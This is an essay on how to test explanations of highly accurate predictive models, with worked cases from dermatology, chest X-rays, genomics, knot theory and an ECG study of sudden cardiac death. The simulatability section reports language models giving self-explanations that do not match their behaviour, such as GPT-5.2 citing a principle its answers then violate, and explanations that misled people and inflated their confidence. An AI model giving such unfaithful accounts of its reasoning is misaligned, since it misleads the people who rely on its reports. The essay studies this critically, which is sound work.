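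Blinding made it harder for the dermatologists to see what they expected, but the circularity remained because every pair had been chosen for its scores. The researchers therefore looked for a feature they could change separately, and picked colour. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 images in one collection by a fixed distance, in different directions around a colour circle, without looking at the programs' scores.

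Making images pinker lowered the melanoma scores from one program, DeepDerm, and raised those from another, Scanoma. Both changes were in the direction the dermatologists' comparisons had suggested. This is good evidence, because a general disturbance from recolouring would be unlikely to shift each program's scores in the expected direction. Shifts of equal size towards other colours also served as controls. The largest average change in any program's score was 0.17, big enough to matter if a phone's camera tints photographs.

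The test falls short of the fair version because nobody had predicted the size of the effect and the images came from the collection that had produced the explanation. It also covers only one feature. DeGrave and colleagues say that existing methods can't reliably change most of the other features without changing something else, so the evidence for hair or skin texture still comes from optimised edits. Darker surrounding skin, which went with malignant scores in ordinary photographs, could reflect skin tone, lighting or camera settings. The edited images can't distinguish between these causes, and a program that responds to skin tone needs a different remedy from one that responds to poor light.

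### Race in chest X-rays

Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks that predicted self-reported race from X-rays with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, even at hospitals that had supplied no training images. The researchers then tested a series of explanations.

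| Proposed explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Disease | Use only X-rays with no recorded finding | 0.95 for Black patients, against 0.94 for all X-rays |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | Predict race from all of them | 0.65 |
| Bone density | Remove the information from the brightest areas | 0.96 and 0.95 in two datasets |
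| The areas that heat maps highlight | Cover those areas | Lower, but at least 0.67 |

The tests that predict race from other records do not change any image, but they limit how much those records can explain. A network that used only body mass index could not predict race better than body mass index itself does. If the best prediction from body mass index has an AUC of 0.55, body mass index alone can't explain an AUC of 0.95.

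Tests that alter the image suggest that the signal is spread across it. Removing any one of nine patches made little difference, and in most cases a single patch was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. The networks also kept their accuracy on images filtered until no anatomy was recognisable. When a signal is this redundant, removing features one at a time can show that no single feature is necessary, but each could still contribute.

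The researchers trained new networks on the filtered images. This shows that the filtered images still contain enough information to predict race, but not that the original network used that information, because a new network can learn to rely on whatever remains. Testing the original network would require running it on the filtered images without retraining it, and those images may be too unlike its training images for it to handle.

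Gichoya and colleagues found no specific feature that explained the result. Networks trained on images from one hospital or one kind of equipment could still predict race, so the researchers concluded that the networks did not rely on local differences in how staff take X-rays. But one hospital can take X-rays in several ways. The beam usually passes from back to front when patients stand, and from front to back when they are in bed. If the share of bedside X-rays differs by race, restricting the data to one hospital does not remove that clue.

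Later work supports this suspicion. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, Lotter (2024) reports that image acquisition settings affect the predictions, and that correcting for them makes a diagnostic model less likely to miss disease in underserved groups. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) found that race can be identified from a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey, even though the count contains no anatomical shapes. Gichoya and colleagues had found no signal in average brightness thresholds for different tissues, which is a cruder measure, so an explanation that fails one test may still pass a better one.

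Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, froze networks trained to diagnose disease, then trained a small classifier to predict race from each network's internal activity. The table gives the AUCs at an outside hospital.

| Images used | Race | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Whole X-ray | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Everything outside the lungs blacked out | 0.566 | 0.696 |
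| Cropped to a rectangle around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Local contrast evened out | 0.624 | 0.738 |

Cropping removed some of the information about race and barely worsened diagnosis. But cropping made almost no difference at the hospital that supplied the training images (0.641 against 0.639), so the effect is not general.

All these race scores are much lower than those in an earlier experiment of the same kind. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the Gichoya study, reports 0.86 for Black patients with the same type of network trained on the same collection of X-rays. Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal views, one X-ray per patient and different racial groups, among other changes, so nobody can tell which change lowered the score. They also point out that a network can contain information about race without using it for diagnosis. Testing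 whether it uses this information would require changing the racial signal in an image and checking whether the diagnosis changes, which is hard while nobody knows what the signal is.

### Antibiotics chosen by their substructures

Chemists can test an explanation on bacteria. Wong and colleagues (2024) measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections, and trained networks to predict this from a molecule's structure. The networks then scored 12,076,365 other molecules. A search program looked in each high-scoring molecule for a substructure, a connected group of atoms, that would score highly by itself.

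That search used the score, so the substructures' high scores don't prove anything about bacteria. The researchers tested the explanation by using the substructures to choose compounds for laboratory experiments. Among the 283 compounds they tested, active ones were more common in the classes the substructures defined. The review *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* (2026) reports that one new class worked against drug-resistant bacteria, including in infected mice.

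How strongly this supports the explanation depends on the comparison group. If compounds with the substructure are active more often than random compounds, the predictor works, but the substructure may have nothing to do with it. A better comparison is with compounds that have equally high scores but lack the substructure. If, for example, 40% of the compounds with the substructure are active and 15% of those without it are, the substructure adds information that the score does not contain.

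Molecules that share a substructure tend to share other properties too, so comparing them does not isolate the substructure's effect. To intervene on the substructure itself, a chemist would replace it in an active compound and test the result alongside a version with an equally large change elsewhere. If only the first change destroys the activity, the substructure is necessary for activity in that compound. This test would not show how the compound harms the bacterium.

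The review calls the explainable method a significant advance over earlier black-box discoveries, such as the antibiotic halicin. But halicin shows that a network can lead researchers to an unusual antibiotic without an explanation. The compounds' success in mice is evidence that they work, but only indirect evidence for the researchers' reason for choosing them.

### DNA patterns edited in living cells

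Transcription factors are proteins that help switch genes on and off by binding to short DNA patterns called motifs. In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) trained a network called BPNet to predict where four of these proteins bind in mouse stem cells. BPNet takes 1,000 letters of DNA as input at a time, and it predicted binding positions about as accurately as a repeat of the experiment did.

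To find out what the network had learned, the researchers inserted pairs of motifs into random DNA at different distances and recorded the predicted binding. A motif for the protein Sox2 increased the predicted binding of another protein, Nanog, but a Nanog motif did not increase that of Sox2. Because these interventions changed only the model's input, they supported only a claim about the model. The researchers also replaced motifs in natural sequences with random letters and saw the same pattern, with smaller effects. The researchers suggest that other motifs nearby may partly compensate for a missing one.

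They then chose a place in the genome with both motifs and used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change two letters in one motif or the other. For each edit, they measured binding in three independently produced groups of cells.

| Motif edited | Protein measured | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sox2 | Sox2 | Loses its binding at the motif | Lost |
| Nanog | Sox2 | No change | No noticeable change |
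| Sox2 | Nanog | Falls throughout the region | Almost gone near the edit, lower at the Nanog motif |
| Nanog | Nanog | Lost at the motif, lower nearby | Lost at the motif, lower nearby |

The most informative prediction is that changing the Nanog motif would leave Sox2 binding unchanged. If any damage to this stretch of DNA disrupted all binding, or if the two proteins helped each other equally, Sox2 binding should have fallen too. The Nanog edit served as a control for the Sox2 edit because it changed the same number of DNA letters in the same region.

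However, four correct predictions at one chosen place do not show how often BPNet is right across the genome. The experiment also did not test part of the explanation. BPNet predicted that Nanog binds best when its partner motifs are about 10.5 letters apart or a multiple of that, which puts them on the same side of the DNA helix. Inserting five letters between two such motifs would move them to opposite sides, so binding should fall. The researchers found the preferred spacing in natural DNA, but they did not report changing it in cells.

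A much larger experiment in mice gives a better idea of the hit rate. Researchers made more than 260 altered versions of seven human enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase the activity of genes in particular tissues. They changed the enhancers in blocks of 12 letters and found that 69% of the blocks were needed for normal activity. Of the motifs that models had predicted to matter, 88% coincided with a change in activity, compared with the 69% expected for blocks chosen at random.

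The models also found only 59% of the blocks that mattered. If both figures apply to blocks, then out of 100 blocks, 69 matter and the models flag about 46, of which 41 matter. Of the 54 unflagged blocks, 28 also matter, so an unflagged block still has about an even chance of mattering. An explanation based on these models would be more reliable about what matters than about what doesn't.

Measuring the result can introduce a further error. Some experiments use an enzyme to find open stretches of DNA, but the enzyme cuts some sequences more readily than others. *ChromBPNet*, which presents a successor to BPNet, shows that a model trained on such data also learns this bias, and that uncorrected explanations highlight it as if it were biology. The method uses a second model to separate out the enzyme's effect. Editing the DNA in a cell would not necessarily expose this mistake unless researchers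 measured the result another way. If they changed a sequence that the enzyme cuts readily and measured the result with the same enzyme, the reading would change as predicted even if the cell's behaviour had not.

### When nobody can intervene

Some interventions are impossible, such as assigning a patient a race, and others would be wrong, such as jailing people at random to test a theory about their faces. Researchers can show randomly edited mug shots to volunteers who play the judge, but the volunteers aren't deciding a real case.

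A natural experiment uses a change that happened for unrelated reasons. Suppose a county begins to let defendants wash and shave before they see the judge. Grooming ratings rise by 0.5 points, and the share of defendants jailed falls by 1 percentage point more than in a neighbouring county without the change. Then

effect of one point of grooming = −1 / 0.5 = −2 percentage points

This works only if the new rule affects jailing solely through grooming. If the county appointed more lenient judges in the same month, the estimate would be wrong. Cases that judges decide without seeing the defendant would be a useful negative control, because nothing should change there if the explanation is right.

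In medicine, inherited gene variants can play a similar role. If fat feeds colon tumours, patients born with a less active version of the protein that binds fatty acids might survive longer when their tumours touch fat. This test works only if the variant affects survival solely through that protein's handling of fat, which is hard to establish because many genes have several effects.

A randomised trial gives stronger evidence, but what it tests depends on what the researchers randomise. Suppose they show a network's risk score for colon cancer to a random half of a group of doctors. Those doctors give more chemotherapy to high-risk patients, and fewer of their patients die. This shows that acting on the score helps. But the result would be the same whether the network found dangerous tumours by the fat beside them, by their depth or by something nobody has named, so it does not favour any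 of these explanations. A failed trial would not refute any of them either, because the chemotherapy might not work.

To test the mechanism, researchers would have to run a randomised trial of a treatment that targets it, such as a drug that stops tumour cells from taking up fat. The explanation predicts that the drug will mainly help patients whose tumours touch fat. In a made-up example, deaths might fall from 30% to 20% among those patients and stay at 15% among the rest. A drug that simply slowed all tumours should help both groups. Such a trial could test the mechanism without using the network.

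## Predicting where the predictor will fail

A superhuman predictor is right about most cases, so almost any explanation of how it works implies that it will be right about the next one too. Rival explanations differ more in which mistakes they predict. If a network recognises men by a darker ring around the optic disc, it should mistake a woman with an unusually dark ring for a man. If it uses the width of the vessels instead, her ring should make no difference.

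### How much a predicted failure is worth

Suppose a woman has a dark ring and narrow vessels, and the network has an 80% chance of calling her a man if the ring explanation is right and a 10% chance if the vessel explanation is right. By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds in favour of the ring explanation by the chance of that result under the ring explanation divided by its chance under the vessel explanation. The last two rows add invented numbers for comparison.

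| Case and result | Chance if it uses the ring | Chance if it uses the vessels | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with a dark ring and narrow vessels, network wrong | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| The same woman, network right | 20% | 90% | 0.22 |
| Ordinary man, network right | 97% | 96% | 1.01 |
| Badly blurred photograph, network wrong | 40% | 40% | 1 |

One mistake about this woman would shift the odds as much as about 200 correct answers on ordinary men. But a predicted failure doesn't support an explanation if its rivals predict it too, as with the blurred photograph.

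A researcher lists the rival explanations and finds or builds cases where they disagree. She writes down the chance of a mistake under each explanation before running the network. She has to choose the cases by their features, because mistakes she has already seen can suggest a hypothesis but can't test it.

If the network made mistakes on seven of ten women like the one above, the odds in favour of the ring would rise by a factor of 8⁷ × 0.22³, or about 23,000. This assumes that the ten results are independent and that one of the two explanations is right. If all ten photographs came from a clinic with dim lighting, a network that responds to dark photographs in general could have made the same seven mistakes.

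### Cases where nothing should happen

A negative control is a case or outcome for which the explanation implies no effect. The simplest kind is a case that lacks the feature named in the explanation, such as the mirrored mammograms for which Mirai predicted low risk. That finding prompted the asymmetry explanation, so a proper test would need new examinations. A control can also be an outcome. For example, a sign of dangerous heart rhythms should not predict deaths unrelated to heart rhythm.

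Researchers can use similar controls to look for shortcuts in a dataset. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that each detect one shortcut, such as image contrast or sharpness. If such a program can separate X-rays of COVID-19 patients from the rest, any network trained on those images could use the same shortcut. The programs found contrast and sharpness shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection, but neither in three collections that medical professionals had compiled. These results don't show whether a network used the shortcuts.

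### COVID-19 networks at new hospitals

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive images from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), its researchers suspected from the start that the networks had learned to recognise the source. Such a network should do well on new images from the same sources and much worse on images from elsewhere, while a network that recognised the disease in the lungs should do well on both.

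DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on 408 COVID-positive X-rays, collected from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. The networks lost half their performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. If that means half the gain over guessing, an AUC of 0.98, for example, would fall to 0.74.

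The shortcut was not the only possible reason for the drop, so the researchers tested two others.

| Rival explanation of the drop | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The networks were too complex and learned irrelevant details | Simpler models lose less | They did not |
| The published X-rays showed visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests | The drop disappears if only X-rays with visible signs count as positive | It remained |

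Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on images like their training images and badly on the others, although the researchers had expected them to generalise better because the positive and negative images came from the same region. The Spanish positives came from several hospitals and the negatives from one, in different periods, which may have been enough to create shortcuts.

The researchers then tested one shortcut, the small markers that label the left or right side of an X-ray. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had a larger effect than the markers on the negative image, and none did on the positive one.

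DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at other hospitals, so shortcuts may explain part of the remaining performance too. They therefore attribute less than half of the original performance to real signs of the disease.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, an earlier study, reports AUCs that show how a source shortcut works. Its training data came from two hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia.

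| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Network, X-rays from both systems together | 0.931 |
| Network, first system only | 0.805 |
| Network, second system only | 0.733 |
| Network, a third system in Indiana | 0.815 |
| Ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, both systems together | 0.861 |

The last row uses no information from the X-rays. In Indiana, the network could no longer raise its score by recognising the hospital. It did about as well there as it had within either of its own hospital systems, so its apparent decline from 0.931 to 0.815 may have little to do with how well it reads lungs.

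### Building counterexamples

When no available case separates two explanations, a program can search for a case that does. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) treats the search as a game between a falsifier and a theory. The falsifier proposes a few cases and a trained network's predictions for them. The theory's side then adjusts whatever the theory leaves unspecified so that it fits those predictions as closely as possible. If even the best fit fails, the cases form an anomaly.

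Their test case was expected utility theory, which holds that people attach a value u to each amount of money and choose the gamble with the highest average value. The economist Maurice Allais constructed a famous anomaly for it by hand in 1953. People first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Some take the certain million the first time and try for the $5 million the second time. But according to the theory, both choices depend on which of these is larger:

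0.11 × u($1 million) or 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0)

No values of u can make the answer differ between the two choices.

The researchers trained a network on people's choices between nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles, then ran the search. It produced 881 anomalies for gambles with two possible payoffs. In 753 of them, the network predicted that people would choose a plainly worse gamble. The others included both known and new types of anomaly.

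An anomaly of this kind shows that the theory does not describe the network. To test whether the theory describes people, the researchers gave 60 of the anomalies to 1,047 new participants. Participants violated the theory in 11.4% of choices for one type of two-payoff anomaly, 8.5% for another and 7.2% for gambles with three payoffs. Rates for the classic anomalies are similar, at roughly 8% to 16%. But careless choices also produce violations. Picking the wrong gamble by mistake 6.1% of the time would be enough to explain a typical three-payoff anomaly. The evidence is stronger for the few anomalies that would require a mistake rate of nearly 20%.

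The same search could test an explanation of a retinal network. If someone claims that the male score depends only on how dark the ring is, the program would look for two photographs with equally dark rings and very different scores, because one such pair would refute the claim.

### From a network's signal to a corrected theorem

The knot study that Duede uses as an example went through every step, from a network's prediction to a counterexample and a proof. A knot is a closed loop in space. For most knots, the space around the loop has a natural geometry, with measurable lengths and a volume. A knot's signature is a whole number that mathematicians calculate by algebra, and nobody had known that it was related to this geometry.

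Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) report in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* that a second network, given only the three geometric measurements that had mattered most, predicted the signature with the same 78% accuracy as the original. The mathematicians combined these measurements into one number, the natural slope. A linear formula using only the slope also reached 78%, so the slope accounted for all of the network's gain over guessing.

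They conjectured that there are fixed numbers c₁ and c₂ such that, for every knot of this type,

|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

The claim rules out knots with a small volume and an arbitrarily large gap between the two sides. It held up in several large collections, including about 1.7 million catalogued knots and a million random ones. The researchers then built about 36,000 knots from braids specifically to disprove it, and found counterexamples.

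Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, explain why the conjecture fails. Take three strands of a knot that run in the same direction and give them q full twists. Apart from an error that stays bounded, the slope changes by −9q and the signature by −4q, so the gap changes by

2 × (−4q) − (−9q) = q

Each twist makes the gap larger, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. The corrected theorem says that, for some fixed number c,

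|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

The injectivity radius is small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop. Heavy twisting creates such loops, so the theorem allows larger gaps for the knots that disproved the conjecture. It still rules out a large gap for a knot with a small volume and no short loops. The largest c that any knot had required was about 0.234, and the researchers suggest that 0.3 may always be enough, which a single knot requiring more would refute.

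The sequence is unusually clear because anyone can recalculate a counterexample, and a proof covers every knot. Knots built as hard cases revealed a problem that millions of ordinary successes had not. In this study the network supplied only a hint and people did the rest, but AI systems now also prove long-open conjectures themselves.

### Whether the explanation helps other people predict the model

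A good explanation should let a person or program predict a model's outputs, and the degree to which it does so is called simulatability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, the person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input with its output and explanation, and predict the output for a changed input.

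The task is to predict the model's answer, including when it is wrong. Someone who knows the right answers can predict an accurate model well without any explanation, so the test needs a comparison group that does not get one, and it should include many of the model's mistakes. The result can be expressed as the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

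Most recent tests use language models, which can write explanations of their own answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on tasks such as deciding from a short description whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted each tested model's answer for a similar patient, with and without its explanation. The explanations improved these predictions by between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer.

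Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Swerving violated the stated principle, so one well-chosen case was enough to refute the explanation.

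People seem to benefit less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 5% by the formula above. On 700 questions that is 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be chance. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail in the explanation that did not affect the model's answer. A language model doing the same task agreed with the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time, so results from tests that use models as the audience may not apply to people.

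Results also vary with the task. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from two language models did not help any of five predicting models. After further training, the two language models gave more specific and confident explanations, but these were often wrong. They helped the weaker predicting models and misled the stronger ones.

Tests of written explanations for single units in a network have often used only inputs that activate the unit. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), perhaps the most common test shows people the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and asks whether the description fits. If a unit responds only to dogs, the description "animals" gets a perfect score, because all the strongest images show animals. A picture of a cat would expose the mistake, but the test leaves it out because it doesn't activate the unit.

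Automated tests can have a different flaw, which is that a simple rule can score well without using the explanation. In one standard version, a language model reads a description and decides whether the marked words in a passage fit it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined such tests for 500 components of the language model GPT-2 small. Answering "yes" whenever the middle word was marked gave an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The language models that had read the descriptions scored 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct which words were marked, and the rule's accuracy fell to 0.880 when some of the marks were placed at random.

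Chen removed the positional clue by cutting ordinary text at random places. One model then used descriptions of 49 components to predict where each would be active, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the actual activity. When Chen gave the model descriptions of other components instead, the correlation fell to 0.013. The descriptions therefore contain information about where the components are active, though a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation.

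Good predictions also do not show that every part of an explanation is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses methods that describe a network's internal state in words and score the description by how well a program can reconstruct the state from it. A false clause about the state's purpose can score as well as a true one if its wording leads to a similar reconstruction. Researchers can guard against this by testing predictions that depend on that clause.

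This kind of test doesn't require explanations written by a language model. For example, the ophthalmologists trained by Delavari and colleagues could be asked to predict the network's answer instead of the patient's sex, on photographs that include many of the network's mistakes. A comparison group would get an equally detailed false explanation. If both groups improved equally, the improvement would not be due to the content of the true explanation.

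### Revising an explanation after a failed prediction

When a prediction fails, people usually revise the explanation instead of dropping it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970) that this can be reasonable. He called a series of revisions progressive if each one predicts something new and some of those predictions come true. He called it degenerating if the revisions only account for the failures.

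The corrected knot theorem is a progressive revision because it links the size of the gap to short loops, which the conjecture did not mention. The mathematicians could instead have claimed that the conjecture holds for all knots except unusual ones. Neither the braids nor any later counterexample could have refuted that claim, since anyone could call a knot unusual once it broke the rule.

The same choice arises with the ring. Suppose that at a new clinic the network correctly identifies most women with dark rings, contrary to the prediction. Its defender could offer either of these revisions:

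*The network uses the ring, except at clinics with unusual photographs.*

*The network uses the ring only in photographs centred on the optic disc, and most of this clinic's photographs are centred on the macula.*

The first revision rules out no results, because nobody has defined "unusual". The second predicts that the mistakes will return in disc-centred photographs from the new clinic and disappear in macula-centred ones from the old clinic. It must be tested on new photographs, since the existing ones prompted it. Even if it passes, it explains less of what the network does than the original claim would have, because it covers fewer cases.

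A revised explanation can make a testable prediction and still be wrong. Someone who believed that the COVID-19 networks had learned real signs of disease could have blamed their drop in performance on the different labels at the Spanish hospitals. That was a fair defence because it predicted that better-matched labels would remove the drop, but the drop persisted.

### When the test may be at fault

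An explanation yields predictions only when combined with assumptions about the measurements and the data, as the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out more than a century ago. A prediction may therefore fail because a grader misjudged the rings or because the register listed the wrong sex.

This weakens a test but doesn't make it worthless. In the example of the woman with the dark ring, suppose there is a 20% chance that the test is faulty, and that a faulty test makes the network appear wrong half the time under either explanation. An apparent mistake then has a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74 if the network uses the ring, and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18 if it uses the vessels. The ratio of these chances falls from 8 to 4.1. If better checks reduce the chance of a faulty test to 5%, the ratio rises to 6.5.

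Wrong labels are a particular problem for very accurate predictors. Suppose 1% of patients have the wrong sex on record, and a network's prediction differs from the record in 3% of cases. If it predicts the correct sex for all the mislabelled patients, a third of its apparent mistakes are errors in the record. Anyone who studies a predictor's failures should therefore first check the labels of those cases and of a random sample of its successes.

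The researcher should choose the checks before running the network. For the ring, two graders could score the same photographs independently, and both should notice when a program has darkened a ring by a known amount. If they can't, the test is void regardless of the network's result. When checks aren't chosen in advance, people tend to look for faults only after a result they dislike, and they can find enough faults in most datasets to excuse it. If the checks pass and the prediction still fails, anyone who blames the data has to name a specific fault and predict the result of repeating the test without it.

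## A worked case: the electrocardiogram sign of sudden cardiac death

In June 2026, *Nature* published a study of a network that predicts sudden cardiac death from ordinary electrocardiograms. Using another network, the researchers also found a sign in the electrocardiograms that cardiologists had never described. Readers can see how the explanation held up to criticism because the journal also released the study's peer review file, *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered via deep learning*, in which Obermeyer responds to the referees' comments and reports several new analyses they had asked for.

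Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, led the study. One co-author, Sendhil Mullainathan, had used edited mug shots in a similar way to explain predictions about judges.

### The tracing and the pumping measure

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It has twelve curves, called leads, which show the same heartbeats from different angles. The tall spike in each beat, the QRS complex, appears when electricity spreads through the ventricles, the chambers that pump blood out of the heart. Lead aVL ("augmented vector left") shows this spread from the upper left.

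Sudden cardiac death often begins with ventricular fibrillation or ventricular tachycardia, dangerous rhythms that an implanted defibrillator can stop with a shock. It is hard to know who needs a defibrillator. Doctors rely mainly on an ultrasound measurement of the left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF), the share of the blood in the left ventricle that each beat pushes out. Code & Cure's *How Deep Learning Finds Hidden Clues In A Standard EKG*, a podcast by a physician and an AI researcher, gives 55% to 70% as the usual range. Most people in the Swedish data had no LVEF on record, and a reduced LVEF, defined in the analysis as 35% or less, identified only 18% of the cases that ended in sudden death.

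### What the network predicts

According to Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*, the researchers matched more than 440,000 tracings from about 180,000 Swedish patients to death certificates. They trained a standard type of neural network with 64 layers. Because sudden death is rare, they also trained it on related tasks, such as distinguishing sudden deaths from other deaths and recognising a reduced left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF).

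The researchers compared the network with LVEF, not with cardiologists reading the same tracings. The network is superhuman in the sense that cardiologists knew of no pattern in the tracing that reliably indicated the risk of sudden cardiac death.

The reviewed draft and the published study give different figures. The published figures below come from Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026).

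| | Reviewed draft | Published study |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for sudden death, Sweden | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| AUC for dangerous ventricular rhythms, US | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| AUC for sudden death or arrhythmic arrest, Taiwan | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Share of Swedish tracings flagged as high-risk | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Sudden deaths within a year among those flagged | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| The same among patients with reduced LVEF | 4.4% | 4.6% |

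The Swedish figures differ because the researchers trained the draft's network on 30% of the Swedish data, tested it on another 30% and kept the remaining 40% untouched in a "lockbox". Obermeyer told the editors that if the article moved forward, the team would retrain the network in exactly the same way on the first 60%, freeze it and repeat the main analyses on the rest. He expected it to do at least as well, and accepted that the editors might change course if it didn't. The AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.87, confirming a prediction that could have turned out false. The patients were new, but they came from the same region and health system.

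The draft also reports a negative control, in which the network predicted non-arrhythmic deaths with an AUC of only 0.59 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.66). Obermeyer describes this as approaching random guessing.

Defibrillators provide further evidence, since they help only against dangerous rhythms. In the published study, high-risk patients who had one died suddenly 54.4% less often than expected. Patients did not receive defibrillators at random, but Obermeyer points out that the same method gives results close to those of randomised trials for patients with reduced LVEF.

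### Two explanations that arrived after the results

One of the two referees asked why the network predicted dangerous rhythms better in the US (AUC 0.79) than in Sweden (0.74). Obermeyer suggests that risk varies more among Americans, which makes high-risk tracings easier to pick out. He adds that American hospitals have financial reasons to look for these rhythms and record them.

The network's predictions do vary far more in the US. The threshold that flagged 1.8% of Swedish tracings flagged 22.6% of American ones. But the differences in patients and records would have explained a lower AUC in the US equally well. Obermeyer tried to check how often Swedish doctors monitor patients for these rhythms, but could identify only a handful of patients with portable monitors.

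The other referee noticed that recorded dangerous rhythms in Sweden made up a smaller share of rhythms and sudden deaths combined as predicted risk rose. This could mean that the network also flags people whom a defibrillator would not save. Obermeyer replied that high-risk patients may die before anyone records the rhythm. In his simulation, testing the riskiest tenth of patients about 10% less often was enough to produce the pattern. This shows that his explanation is possible, and the revised article mentions both explanations.

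HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026) reports that, in a planned follow-up, clinicians will notify people with high-risk tracings and offer them a patch that monitors the heart continuously. If some low-risk people wore the patch too, the researchers could compare the two groups without depending on which patients doctors had chosen to test.

### From the score to a slurred wave

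To find out what the network responds to, the researchers used a generative model to edit a low-risk patient's tracing in small steps until the network rated it high-risk.

Some of the changes were familiar. Code & Cure mentions a leftward shift of the heart's electrical axis and poor R-wave progression, in which the spike fails to grow from one chest lead to the next. Finding known signs suggests that the method can produce medically meaningful changes, but it doesn't validate the new sign.

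The new sign was in lead aVL. In an ordinary tracing, the spike comes down steeply and dips below the baseline before returning to it. In the high-risk version, it comes down slowly, as if slurred, and never dips below the baseline.

This description contains two features that can occur separately. One referee called the sign a missing S wave (the dip below the baseline), while Patient Care Online describes slurring at the end of the R wave (the upward spike). An R wave could fall steeply and stop at the baseline, or fall slowly and still be followed by a dip below it. Two cardiologists looking for "the aVL sign" could therefore disagree about the same patient.

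The researchers turned the sign into two numbers that a program can calculate from the QRS complex. The first difference measures how fast the voltage changes, and the second difference measures how fast that rate changes. A slurred wave should have lower values of both. Obermeyer calls them a simple proxy for the shape in the edited tracings, which is only part of what the network uses.

### The referee's question about lead aVL

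One referee was surprised that a single lead mattered so much. The referee asked whether the researchers had repeated the experiment, whether other leads ever changed more, and how well the network would do with only aVL or any other single lead.

Obermeyer replied that in several runs the changes in aVL had consistently been the most visible. That was a judgment by eye, so the researchers also calculated both differences in every lead and trained twelve new networks, each on one lead. The last column of the table gives the share of sudden deaths within a year among the 1.8% of tracings that each new network rated riskiest.

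| Lead | AUC, first difference | AUC, second difference | AUC, network trained on this lead | Sudden deaths in its high-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 3.4% |
| II | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 3.6% |
| III | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 2.1% |
| aVR | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 3.8% |
| **aVL** | **0.58** | **0.58** | **0.79** | **3.0%** |
| aVF | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 3.3% |
| V1 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 3.4% |
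| V2 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 3.4% |
| V3 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 4.1% |
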